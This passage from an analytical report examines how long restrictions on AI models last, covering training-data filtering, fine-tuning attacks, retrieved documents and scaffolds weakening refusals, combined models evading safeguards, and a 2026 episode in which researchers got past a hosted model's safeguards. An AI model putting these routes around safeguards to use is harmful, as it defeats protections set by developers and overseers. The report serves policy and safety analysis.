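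In the first column, document filtering failed after about 100,000 tokens of further training, roughly 3,000 times fewer than the biology models withstood. The main reason is probably that the two results were measured differently. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, while the biology quiz requires specific facts. A claim about how long filtering lasts is therefore of little use unless it specifies the test.

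The advantage of suppression also depends on the measure. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack and tested the models on medical questions, the suppressed model scored below the document-filtered one throughout, but its final score matched that of the token-filtered one. Even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01 per cent of the largest model's pretraining data.

Suppression also damaged related knowledge. In the smallest model, it roughly doubled the drop in performance on biology questions that document filtering had caused. In the largest, it increased the drop by about a third, but the researchers had also used a weaker setting there, so model size may not fully explain the smaller increase.

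### Would it work in a much larger model?

The models in these studies are small by current standards, and no public experiment has compared a filtered and an unfiltered version of a leading model. OpenAI tested a far larger model, gpt-oss, but had only halved its biology data, with no clear effect. O'Brien and colleagues note that several developers mention filtering, but none explains precisely what it removed or how it checked the result.

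Filtering removes more of the unwanted ability in larger models, as Maiwald and colleagues found and as Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, had found earlier in text models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. It is less clear how the effort needed to restore the ability changes with size. As a share of pretraining, it grew in the protein models but shrank in Glarou and Jaggi's text models. Their largest document-filtered model needed slightly fewer tokens to regain the ability than the smallest, although it had trained on nine times as many. Each token takes about nine times as much computation in the larger model, so the attacker's total computation still rose, but much more slowly than the developer's. If that pattern continued, undoing the filtering would take a shrinking share of the computation used to train the model.

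### Keeping the knowledge for people who need it

A filter that removes dangerous biology also removes material that vaccine researchers and doctors use. The quizzes O'Brien and colleagues chose can't measure this loss well, since a low score on the restricted subject counts as success regardless of who would use the model. Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could train a filtered model on the missing material afterwards and offer that version separately. They expect this training to be reasonably efficient for a developer but still quite expensive for an attacker. Both would need about the same computation, however, so the protection depends on the attacker having less to spend, and filtering would stop a hobbyist more reliably than a government.

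Another approach is to train on everything but confine the sensitive knowledge to a small, known set of weights, which the developer deletes before publishing the model. Maiwald and colleagues, who describe work on this by three teams, say its advantage over filtering is that one training run produces two models, a complete one for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else. Someone who obtained the complete weights would bypass the restriction, so the developer would have to guard them as closely as those of any closed model. The reduced model would still have to pass the same fine-tuning tests as a filtered one, because an attacker could teach it the subject again.

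### Behaviour is harder to leave out

The *Deep Ignorance* results concern facts, and filtering seems to work much less well on behaviour. The paper discusses two studies in which other researchers filtered toxic and harmful text out of the training data. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to manipulate through their input than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues also attacked one set of these models themselves and found that filtering didn't consistently improve resistance to fine-tuning either.

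O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, so removing those documents removes the knowledge. Rudeness, or a willingness to help with anything, doesn't depend on particular facts, and a model can pick it up from ordinary text. Some exposure to bad behaviour may even help a model recognise and avoid it. Their hypothesis fits the results so far, but nobody has tested it across many kinds of behaviour.

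If these findings are right, removing specialist virology documents from the training data is a fairly durable way to keep that knowledge out of a model, at least against attackers with modest budgets. A developer could not use the same method to stop a model from ever acting online, because planning, following instructions and formatting requests correctly appear throughout the text that makes a model useful. That restriction would have to rely on later training or on limits outside the model.

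## What tools, retrieval and plug-ins give back to a restricted model

Filtering training data can keep specialist virology out of a model's weights, but it can't stop someone from pasting a virology paper into the model's input. Similarly, a model that is poor at arithmetic can call a calculator, and a short program can act on the answers of a model that only answers questions. None of these workarounds changes the weights, so a restriction that withstands 10,000 steps of fine-tuning may offer no protection against them.

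How much tools, retrieval and plug-ins restore depends on what the model lacks. A document may supply a missing fact, but a missing skill has to come from software, written instructions or another model, and these rarely supply all of it. A model that is already good at choosing what to do next may need only a simple scaffold to act autonomously.

### Documents that contain the answer

To test the effect of supplying documents, O'Brien and colleagues used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that an AI model wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be ones that experts could already answer and that non-experts would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. Each model took the test closed-book and then open-book, with the abstract in its input.

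In this test, filtered models could use the supplied text. Circuit breaking made that harder, including when the researchers added it to a filtered model, but no defence withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. This is probably because fine-tuning quickly undoes circuit breaking, leaving a filtered model that can still use a supplied passage. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can both fine-tune it and supply it with text.

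This test makes retrieval as easy as possible, because somebody has already found the right passage. It is also weak evidence about danger, since a non-expert who finds the question trivial with the abstract doesn't need a model to answer it. O'Brien and colleagues similarly argue that if a search tool can find the harmful information, a person could use the tool directly, so the model probably adds little.

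That argument is weaker for a paper that the reader can't follow. A model that explains such a paper gives a novice something that a search engine doesn't. It is unclear whether a filtered model could explain one, because specialist papers assume background knowledge that the filter may have removed, and the open-book test leaves out difficult documents by design.

A developer that hosts its own model can use this weakness to give selected users access to restricted knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest connecting a filtered model to a database of sensitive biology only for trusted users. The developer could then withdraw the knowledge by disconnecting the database, without retraining the model.

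### Retrieved text and refusals

Retrieved documents can also make a model less likely to refuse. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025) measured this effect in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers with the help of retrieved documents. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers 0.3 per cent of the time without retrieval, and 7.9 per cent with documents that an automated classifier had labelled safe.

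Safe documents accounted for 81.8 per cent of the model's unsafe answers with retrieval, mostly because they were so common. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) reports that 94.7 per cent of the documents retrieved in the earlier study were safe. If that share applies to the Llama-3-8B runs, unsafe documents led to unsafe answers roughly 30 per cent of the time, about four times as often as safe ones. The labels are also uncertain, because the classifier was trained mainly to judge answers, and some "safe" documents may have contained information that the model could repurpose.

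Indira Saravanan and Fraser separated the effect of the information from the effect of the topic. They asked five open-weight models 346 harmful questions, each under four conditions: with no documents, with a Wikipedia article containing the answer, with articles on the same topic that didn't contain it, and with articles on unrelated, harmless subjects. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Its first column, included for comparison, comes from a separate set of harmless questions.

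| Model | Harmless, answer supplied | Harmful, no documents | Harmful, answer supplied | Harmful, same topic only | Harmful, unrelated documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 90.1 | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.8 | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 84.4 | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4 14B | 91.9 | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.4 | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

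Every model correctly answered at least 2.9 times as many harmful questions when given an article containing the answer. Ministral and Qwen then answered harmful questions about as often as harmless ones, so their refusals apparently had very little effect once the answer was available. Llama and Phi answered fewer than half as many harmful questions as harmless ones, which suggests that their refusals still blocked many of them. The two sets of questions differ, so this comparison is rough.

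Because a correct answer isn't always harmful, the researchers also had three automated safety classifiers judge every response. All five models gave the most harmful responses when the answer was in the documents. When the articles were only on the same topic, Gemma, Llama and Ministral gave harmful responses at about their original rate or below it, while Phi became slightly more harmful and Qwen more so. Documents that are only related to a dangerous subject therefore seem to weaken refusals in some models but not others, although the earlier study had suggested that such documents might be enough.

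Models gave the safest responses when they were given unrelated articles, but this is poor evidence of caution. Indira Saravanan and Fraser had predicted that models in this condition would decline mainly because they couldn't find the answer in the documents. A model that declines for that reason may well answer once someone supplies a better document.

Qwen ranked third for safety among the five models when tested without documents, and last when the documents held the answer. A clinic that compared models before connecting one to its library of medical journals could therefore choose the wrong one. It would have to repeat the comparison with the library connected.

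The evidence on agents, which choose their own searches and act on the results, is less controlled. O'Brien and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yu and colleagues as showing that models with retrieval tools often fail to behave safely. Indira Saravanan and Fraser note that, according to Yu and colleagues, the decline in safety is largely independent of what the model retrieves. That is hard to reconcile with Indira Saravanan and Fraser's own controlled experiment, in which models given unrelated articles behaved safely. The set-ups may explain the difference, since an agent works through a task over many steps, whereas the models in the experiment received a fixed set of articles and answered once. The experiment supports a narrower claim, that a document containing the answer makes a harmful response more likely.

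### Measuring a tool in units of training

The value of a tool is harder to express than the value of a document, because different tools help with different tasks, and five points on a mathematics test aren't comparable with five points on a test of general knowledge. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit. They asked how much more computation a developer would have had to spend on training to get the same improvement without the addition. If *C* is the computation used to train the model, and *C*′ is the amount that would match the improved score without the addition, then

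compute-equivalent gain = *C*′ / *C*

Suppose a model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ operations scores 60 per cent on a mathematics test, and 70 per cent with a calculator. If a model of the same family would need 10²⁵ training operations to reach 70 per cent without the calculator, the gain is 10²⁵ / (2 × 10²⁴) = 5, meaning the calculator raises the score as much as five times the training computation would. On a history test, the calculator may not improve the score at all.

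Most of the additions that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. Toolformer was a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to call a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. Fine-tuning Toolformer took about 0.1 per cent of the computation used in its original training. An agent scaffold had a gain of more than 10 on a programming test without further training, although it made the model about 80 times as expensive to run.

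These figures came from other teams' published results, and many are lower bounds. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single figure but thought together they gave a fair idea of the typical benefit. The models are also several generations old.

Epoch AI's newer *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applies the same measure to models trained to work through a problem in writing before answering. It estimates a gain of around a factor of 10 on difficult science and mathematics tests, with a plausible range from 1 to 100. For one pair of Claude models, Epoch AI attributed the gain about equally to the training, which changes the weights, and to the extra writing at the time of use, which does not. Because the two effects multiply, an equal split of a total gain of 10 would mean a factor of about 3 from the extra writing alone. About a tenth of the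 benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, and the estimates depend on guesses about which older model each reasoning model was developed from.

Gains of this size are another problem for rules that classify models by training computation, such as Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ operations. A tool with a gain of 5 would let a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations match a model at the cap on one kind of task. Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", in which protective measures would start at a level of ability below the one considered dangerous, to leave room for additions that nobody has built yet.

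The measure doesn't apply well to restricted models. It compares an addition with more training on ordinary data, but more training on filtered data might never teach a model the facts that the filter removed. A single document containing those facts could then help more than any amount of such training. A calculator would restore none of the missing biology, however much it improved the model's mathematics. Both sets of estimates describe how far an addition extends the abilities of unrestricted models, not how much of a removed ability it restores.

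### Instructions from someone who knows the job

A common kind of plug-in for agents is a "skill", a folder of written instructions for a type of task, sometimes with scripts, templates and reference material. The agent's scaffold loads the folder when it seems relevant. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted about two million skills in public collections and measured how much good ones help, using 87 tasks from eight fields and 18 combinations of model and scaffold. They rejected any skill that gave away the solution to a particular task, to make sure they were testing expertise.

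Skills that people had written and checked raised the average pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent. All 18 combinations improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points. In the same scaffold, the open-weight model GLM 5.1 with skills passed 58.4 per cent of the tasks, compared with 51.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 without them. A user who can't access the strongest model can sometimes make up the difference with good instructions.

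The gains were largest in natural science, where the pass rate rose from 42.0 to 70.8 per cent. In cybersecurity it rose from 29.5 to 48.4 per cent, but in mathematics only from 45.7 to 55.4. Li and colleagues think that skills help most in fields whose working methods are rare in pretraining data. Deliberately filtering a subject makes its methods rare in that data, so a well-written skill might restore much of the lost ability. However, none of the 18 combinations involved a deliberately filtered model, which might lack the scientific knowledge needed to follow the instructions. The results for science and cybersecurity also rest on only 14 and 7 tasks respectively.

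Models were bad at writing such instructions for themselves. In the three combinations where Li and colleagues tried this, agents that first wrote their own skills scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than agents with none. Some never found the skills they had written, some put effort into writing skills when they needed it for the task, and some followed instructions that were wrong but confidently worded.

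A useful skill evidently does not always need an expert author. *Skill∞* (2026) reports an automatic method that starts from a generic skill and improves it. The pass rate on SkillsBench tasks was 60.7 per cent with its skills, 56.4 with skills written by people, 45.5 with no skills and 42.9 with skills that the agent wrote unaided. But any such method needs a way to tell a better skill from a worse one. Every SkillsBench task comes with an automatic test, whereas laboratory work rarely offers a test as quick or clear.

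A stronger model can also do the expert's part. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, reasoned somewhat better with a scaffold it built for itself and much better with scaffolds built by stronger models. Scaffolds from different builders corrected partly different weaknesses. The stronger model thus passes on some of its ability without changing the weaker model's weights.

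Combining models can defeat restrictions that work in each model separately. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that one pair of models succeeded at a harmful coding task 43 per cent of the time, although neither succeeded more than about 3 per cent of the time alone. A developer who tests one model on its own can't detect this, and a restriction that was adequate at release may become inadequate when another company releases a model that can be combined with the first. Better refusals may not help if none of the individual requests is objectionable.

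### A loop that turns answers into actions

In the simplest agent scaffold, which worried the designers of Scientist AI, software repeatedly prompts the model for an action, carries it out and returns the result. This loop supplies a means of acting, a record of what has happened and a reason to continue, which a model that only answers questions lacks.

A scaffold doesn't have to be elaborate. METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, compared its own general scaffolds, one of which is little more than this loop, with specialised products from two AI companies. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that the specialised scaffolds didn't outperform the general ones with the two models tested, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. This suggests that a cleverer scaffold is unlikely to make today's agents suddenly far more capable. But a developer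 who wants a capable model to stay passive still has reason to worry, because the basic loop takes little skill to write.

Other comparisons found large differences between scaffolds. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent with a standard scaffold, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, and 99.9 per cent with one that preserves its earlier reasoning and compresses long histories. The second run also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the model still scored 96.7 per cent in the second scaffold with its reasoning effort set to none. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had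 described a similar effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

These results are compatible with METR's if a scaffold matters most when it lacks something the model needs. An agent that loses its earlier reasoning has to work the game out repeatedly. Once a scaffold provides memory and a way to act, further refinements may add little. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who analysed a public leaderboard of agents, say that in some cases the choice of scaffold matters nearly as much as the choice of model. Nobody can tell in advance which cases those will be.

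Preserving GPT-6 Astra's reasoning probably let it use an ability that was already in its weights, but some scaffolds seem to add abilities that the weights lack. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes attempts to train models to do unaided what a model of the same size could do with a scaffold. The attempts always fell short, although larger models, longer written reasoning and simpler scaffolds narrowed or closed the gap.

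The paper's explanation comes from the theory of computation. A network has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of sequential steps before it produces an answer. A search, such as checking whether any route connects two points on a large map, may take more steps. A scaffold can call the model as many times as the search requires. The proof assumes that *NL* ⊄ *TC*⁰, roughly that some search problems are impossible for circuits of fixed depth. Most theorists believe this, but nobody has proved it.

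This limits what the tests in earlier sections can establish. Fine-tuning a model to bring out its hidden abilities reveals what the weights can do, but even a skilled tester could miss an ability the model has only when combined with a scaffold. Anyone who wants to know whether a model can act on its own has to test it in a scaffold, and again when scaffolds improve.

### What the user or the model still has to supply

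Tools that offer no new information or computation do much less. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026) gave coding agents a notepad for their reasoning and, separately, a tool for tracking competing hypotheses. Neither changed the agents' behaviour much. The notes mostly repeated reasoning that the agents produced anyway, and the agents rarely kept several hypotheses going, even with a tool for tracking them.

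A filtered model may also not know the specialist term that would lead to the right paper, or recognise the paper when it appears. In RAG-Safety-Bench, articles on the right topic gave models little or no help unless they contained the answer, and Gemma did far worse with them than with no articles. Models can still fail after loading the right material. Li and colleagues found that agents usually opened the relevant skills, and that many of the remaining failures came afterwards.

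Tacit skill is know-how that people acquire through practice and can't fully write down, such as noticing that a cell culture looks wrong, so documents are a poor source of it. None of the experiments described here involved laboratory work, so they can't show how much of this skill a model with tools could replace. OpenAI's specially trained version of gpt-oss remained well below experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, which hints that such a model might not replace all of it. Machines may take over some of the manual work. Davidson and colleagues mention a system that connected a language model to robotic equipment for making chemicals, though somebody still has to work out why a reaction failed.

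In a long project, a model's success depends heavily on whether it can recognise its failures. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and a model with documents gets each one right 80 per cent of the time. If it never notices its mistakes, it has about a 1 per cent chance (0.8²⁰) of completing the task. If it can tell when a step has failed and gets up to two more independent tries, its chance rises to 99.2 per cent on each step and about 85 per cent on the whole task. Real steps vary in difficulty, and a repeated attempt often repeats the same mistake. Even so, a high score on single questions with supplied documents can greatly exaggerate what a model will achieve in a long project, and better error-checking would remove much of the protection.

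Filtering is therefore most useful against novices, who are least able to find the right paper, judge whether it is sound, or notice that the model has misread it. A specialist can do all of this and supply whatever information the model lacks, but also needs the model less. People in between are a harder case. A trained biologist working outside their own field, for example, knows how to search the literature and would gain a lot from a model that reads quickly. No published experiment has measured how much a filtered model with documents helps such a person.

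The protection also shrinks as other people publish better documents, skills and scaffolds, which the developer can't control. A company that hosts a filtered model with circuit breaking keeps more of the protection, because circuit breaking can still block the use of supplied documents as long as customers can't fine-tune the model.

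## Who controls what is added after release

How long a restriction lasts depends partly on who is allowed to add what to the model after its release. People who want to put limits in the system around a model rely on its provider, the company that runs it for others, to control those additions. How much control the provider has depends greatly on how it offers the model.

### Four ways to offer a model

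| Arrangement | Who can add what | Who can see the addition | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Anyone can add anything | Whoever made it, and anyone they share it with | Whoever runs that copy |
| Provider-run fine-tuning service | Customers add training, through the examples they send | The provider, which holds the examples and the altered model | The provider |
| Hosted model with third-party plug-ins | Outside companies write plug-ins, and users switch them on | The provider sees what passes between the model and the plug-in; the plug-in's owner sees the rest | The provider can disconnect a plug-in, but can't undo what it has done |
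| Hosted model with fixed tools | Only the provider adds tools, though users can still paste in documents | The provider | The provider |

A provider that runs a fine-tuning service can read the training examples and reject suspicious ones. Harmless examples can also weaken refusals, so the provider has to test the fine-tuned model too. It can then delete the model, or keep running its usual filters, which fine-tuning doesn't affect.

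With third-party plug-ins, nobody sees the whole process. If a travel plug-in books a flight, the model's provider can read the model's request and the reply, but may not know which other companies received the traveller's details. The plug-in's owner can also change the service after the provider has approved it.

A provider has the most control when the model's tools are fixed, as long as it doesn't also sell access through an API. A customer with API access can write a scaffold, a program that carries out the model's answers, and the provider sees only the text going in and out. The provider may be unable to tell whether a person will read a list of commands or a program will run them.

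In all three hosted arrangements, an input filter checks each request, the model answers, and an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. Every step runs on the provider's computers, so a user can try to fool the filters but can't skip them. The filters are separate programs that the model doesn't need, so anyone who has the weights can run it without them.

### Giving a plug-in no more than it needs

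The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), has a companion report on AI agents. The first of its ten principles is least privilege, a long-standing rule in computer security that each part of a system gets only the access it needs for its task.

Suppose the clinic connects its model to a plug-in that books appointments. The plug-in doesn't need to read medical records or cancel other people's appointments, so the clinic can give it a digital key that the booking server accepts only for viewing free times and entering a patient's name in one of them. If a malicious email tricks the model into trying to cancel every appointment, the server rejects the request. This protection works even if fine-tuning has removed all of the model's caution, because the server enforces it.

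Permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. If one plug-in can only read patient records and another can only send email, neither can leak the records by itself, but a model connected to both could copy a record into an email. Somebody has to check the whole set of permissions, which is difficult when different companies write the plug-ins and each user chooses a different combination. Bengio and colleagues conclude that no single organisation can make agents secure, because developers, cloud companies and the businesses that use agents each control a part.

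Least privilege also does little to limit what a model writes. If a model is able to explain how to make a dangerous virus, the only permission it needs is to answer the question.

### Unable or prevented

A safety case can argue that a model is unable to do something harmful or that something prevents it from doing so. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) draw roughly this distinction in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. They divide a safety case into claims, evidence, and the arguments that connect them, and they separate capability-based claims from constraint-based ones. They expect real safety cases to mix the types.

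To show that a model is unable to help with a cyberattack, a developer has to remove the model's refusals, give it good tools and find that it still fails. A developer who admits that the model is capable can instead try to show that the system prevents such help, but must then test the filters, the access rules and its own speed in responding to misuse.

Refusal training is built into a model's weights, but it counts as prevention because the model can still do what it is trained to refuse. Filtering the training data can support a claim that the model lacks an ability. A developer that publishes a model's weights has to rely mainly on the model's inability, as OpenAI did when it released gpt-oss.

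Additions can undermine both claims. A new scaffold may give a model an ability it lacked when the developer tested it, and a plug-in may provide a way around a filter. Lee and colleagues add that a company often builds its product on a model that someone else updates, sometimes without notice. The clinic could be using a different model the day after it thoroughly tested its system.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

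On 9 June 2026, the AI company Anthropic released one model under two names. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. For Mythos 5, Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards and offered the model to a small group of organisations that defend software and infrastructure.

Much of the difference between the versions lay outside the weights. With Fable 5, separate AI classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to train a rival model on its answers. When they detected one, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic also kept customers' data for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests. It planned a third version for selected biologists, without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones. Offering three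 versions this way is much easier than training three models on different data.

Anthropic advertised Mythos 5 as having the strongest cybersecurity abilities of any model, so it couldn't claim that the model was unable to help hackers. Its case for releasing Fable 5 therefore depended on safeguards to prevent such help. Participants in an outside bug bounty found no universal jailbreak, a technique that lets someone use a model as if its safeguards weren't there, in more than 1,000 hours of testing. However, the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief early test, and Anthropic said it was probably impossible to rule them out completely.

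Fable 5 was available for three days. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told US officials on 11 June that its researchers had got past some of the model's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials. The next day, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from both models, including those in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The order came at 5.21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

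The two sides disagreed about how much the Amazon researchers had shown. Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. But it reports that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including one of its own older, smaller models, could produce the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, told Axios that the government's response seemed out of proportion to the findings. Willison's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* (2026) quotes her argument that removing the ability in question would make the model worse at repairing software.

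Officials thought Anthropic had been careless. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the chief executive had refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). A source familiar with the company told Nolan that officials had given it 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had not previously told it of any national security threat. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

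Much of the published technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing down the findings. Moussouris saw Amazon's report because Anthropic shared it with her. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four House members asked for the technical evaluations behind the order and asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability and remained unrestricted. If they did, suspending Fable 5 would have done little to keep that ability from attackers.

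Mythos 5 returned first. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a letter of 26 June that allowed listed organisations to use it, while Fable 5 stayed restricted. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, but it was probably easier to approve because the government could decide who used it. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the disputed technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests. The company also says that researchers at the department's testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department had shut down a product whose safeguards its own specialists rated highly.

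### What the suspension shows about control

Anthropic withdrew the model within hours and changed its safeguards within weeks, which it could not have done for copies of published weights. This is strong evidence for putting limits around a model. The weaker part of the arrangement was the decision about when to use that control, because nobody had agreed how serious a bypass must be to justify a withdrawal. Anthropic has since proposed rating each one by four criteria:

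- how far it takes a user beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how much work it takes to turn it into an attack;
- how easily other people could find it.

The first criterion compares the model with existing tools, so the same bypass would get a lower rating as rival models improved, even if the safeguard stayed equally weak. This makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, but lower ratings over time wouldn't show that safeguards were improving.

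Control by a provider also means that customers can lose access. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned companies that their internal tools and agents might be calling the suspended models indirectly. Nolan reports that European politicians responded by calling for AI that a foreign government can't switch off. Some customers may therefore prefer open-weight models, which no provider can withdraw or repair. If governments order shutdowns often or unpredictably, they may reduce the number of systems that can be shut down.

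The legal basis for the order is uncertain too. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a foreign user's questions is probably not an export under existing rules, because the user never receives the weights. Giving a foreigner the weights probably is an export. On this reading, the government has less legal authority over hosted models, which a provider can still withdraw, than over weights, which nobody can recall once they have spread.

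### When a modifier becomes a provider

When one company changes another's model, the law must specify which of them is responsible for the result. The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out when a company that modifies such a model also becomes a provider.

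Who controls what is added after release depends on whether the change is significant. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) says that regulators will judge this case by case, looking at the model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk (roughly, the risk of large-scale harm). They will generally presume that a change is significant if it uses more than one-third of the computation used to train the original. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) calls this figure an "indicative criterion" and notes that it doesn't apply to the original developer, whose later changes count as part of the same model.

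If a modifier doesn't know how much computation was used to train the original model, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives the threshold for becoming a provider as one-third of 10²³ operations for general-purpose models and one-third of 10²⁵ for those with systemic risk. According to the overview, a company also becomes the provider, even without changing the weights, if it builds a model into a product for the EU market when the original developer has explicitly excluded use in the EU.

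The one-third test spares small users a lot of work. Without it, a clinic that fine-tuned a model on its own notes might have to meet the obligations of a company that trains models from scratch. But the test measures how much computation someone used, and removing a restriction can take very little. For changes to the same model, the number of training tokens is a reasonable guide to computation:

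| Further training | Share of original training | One-third threshold is larger by |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring filtered virus knowledge in Maiwald and colleagues' largest protein model | 0.4% | About 80 times |
| The longest attack on O'Brien and colleagues' filtered biology models, which did not succeed | 0.055% | About 600 times |
| An illustration: 10 texts of 1,000 tokens, used 10 times each, on a model trained on 2 trillion tokens | 0.000005% | Nearly 7 million times |

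The third row is about the size of the fine-tuning that can undo refusals or ordinary unlearning. The gap in cost is just as wide. If a rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour, one-third of 10²⁵ operations would cost about $4.6 million. Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals for less than 20 cents.

A company could therefore remove a model's refusals without coming near the one-third threshold. The case-by-case test might still cover this change, since an unrestricted model could pose a greater systemic risk. But according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers only "in exceptional circumstances", when they exceed the one-third threshold. Even then, their obligations cover only the modification.

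Regulators could instead ask whether a modified model still passes the safety tests that the original passed. That would catch changes that weaken safety, however little compute they took, and ignore large changes that leave it intact. But many small organisations would have to run the tests, most of them would find nothing wrong, and someone would have to maintain tests that are hard to game. The one-third rule is a workable way to decide who has trained something close to a new model, but it is poor at identifying who has removed a restriction.

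### Months of delay

A restriction on a hosted model is useful only until people can get the same ability elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones on common benchmarks, depending on the ability. Casper and colleagues had earlier cited 6 to 12 months. These ranges are too wide to show whether the gap is shrinking.

Anthropic introduced its first model of this class, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. A lag of 3 to 12 months would put an open-weight equivalent between July 2026 and April 2027. This is only a rough guide, because a model can match another on general benchmarks and still be worse at finding and exploiting software flaws.

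Scaffolds may shorten the delay. In *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier says that a company in Prague reproduced Anthropic's few verifiable cybersecurity results with a smaller, cheaper model and more sophisticated software around it. He thinks a ban can delay the problem only briefly. The example suggests that comparing models without their scaffolds can overstate how much time defenders have, though it doesn't show that the smaller model matched Mythos in general. Open-weight developers could also catch up faster by training on a closed model's answers, which is one reason Anthropic uses classifiers to look for attempts to do so.

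The value of a delay depends on what people do with it. In cybersecurity, a provider can give defenders early access to new abilities and withhold them from the public while the defenders repair their software. Bengio and colleagues report that new models have increased the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000 per cent, so even a few months could allow many repairs. But defenders still have to fix the flaws they find, and organisations that update slowly will gain less from the delay.

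There are fewer quick fixes in biology. Developing a vaccine or getting companies around the world to screen orders for synthetic DNA may take longer than the lag. A provider can't keep dangerous biology out of circulation for many years by restricting its own service, because it doesn't control what other developers release. Bengio and colleagues describe careful selection and filtering of training data as currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release. Filtering would keep an ability scarce only if every developer of a sufficiently capable open-weight model did it, including those in countries that don't require it.

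## What aircraft show about built-in limits

Airliners have flown for nearly four decades with software that can override the pilot. Engineers have proposed similar software to keep hijackers away from cities, and a drone manufacturer has used it to keep hobbyists away from airports. How well these limits last has depended largely on whether the people they restrain can access the software.

### Hard limits and soft limits

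An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which it stays controllable and intact. Flight envelope protection is software that stops the pilot from taking the aircraft outside that range. Modern versions rely on fly-by-wire controls, in which computers read the pilot's control movements and send electrical signals to the moving surfaces on the wings and tail. Airbus (2023) says its full set of protections began with the A320, introduced in 1988. They prevent the aircraft from stalling (losing lift because the wing meets the air at too steep an angle), flying too fast, pitching or banking too steeply, and overloading its structure.

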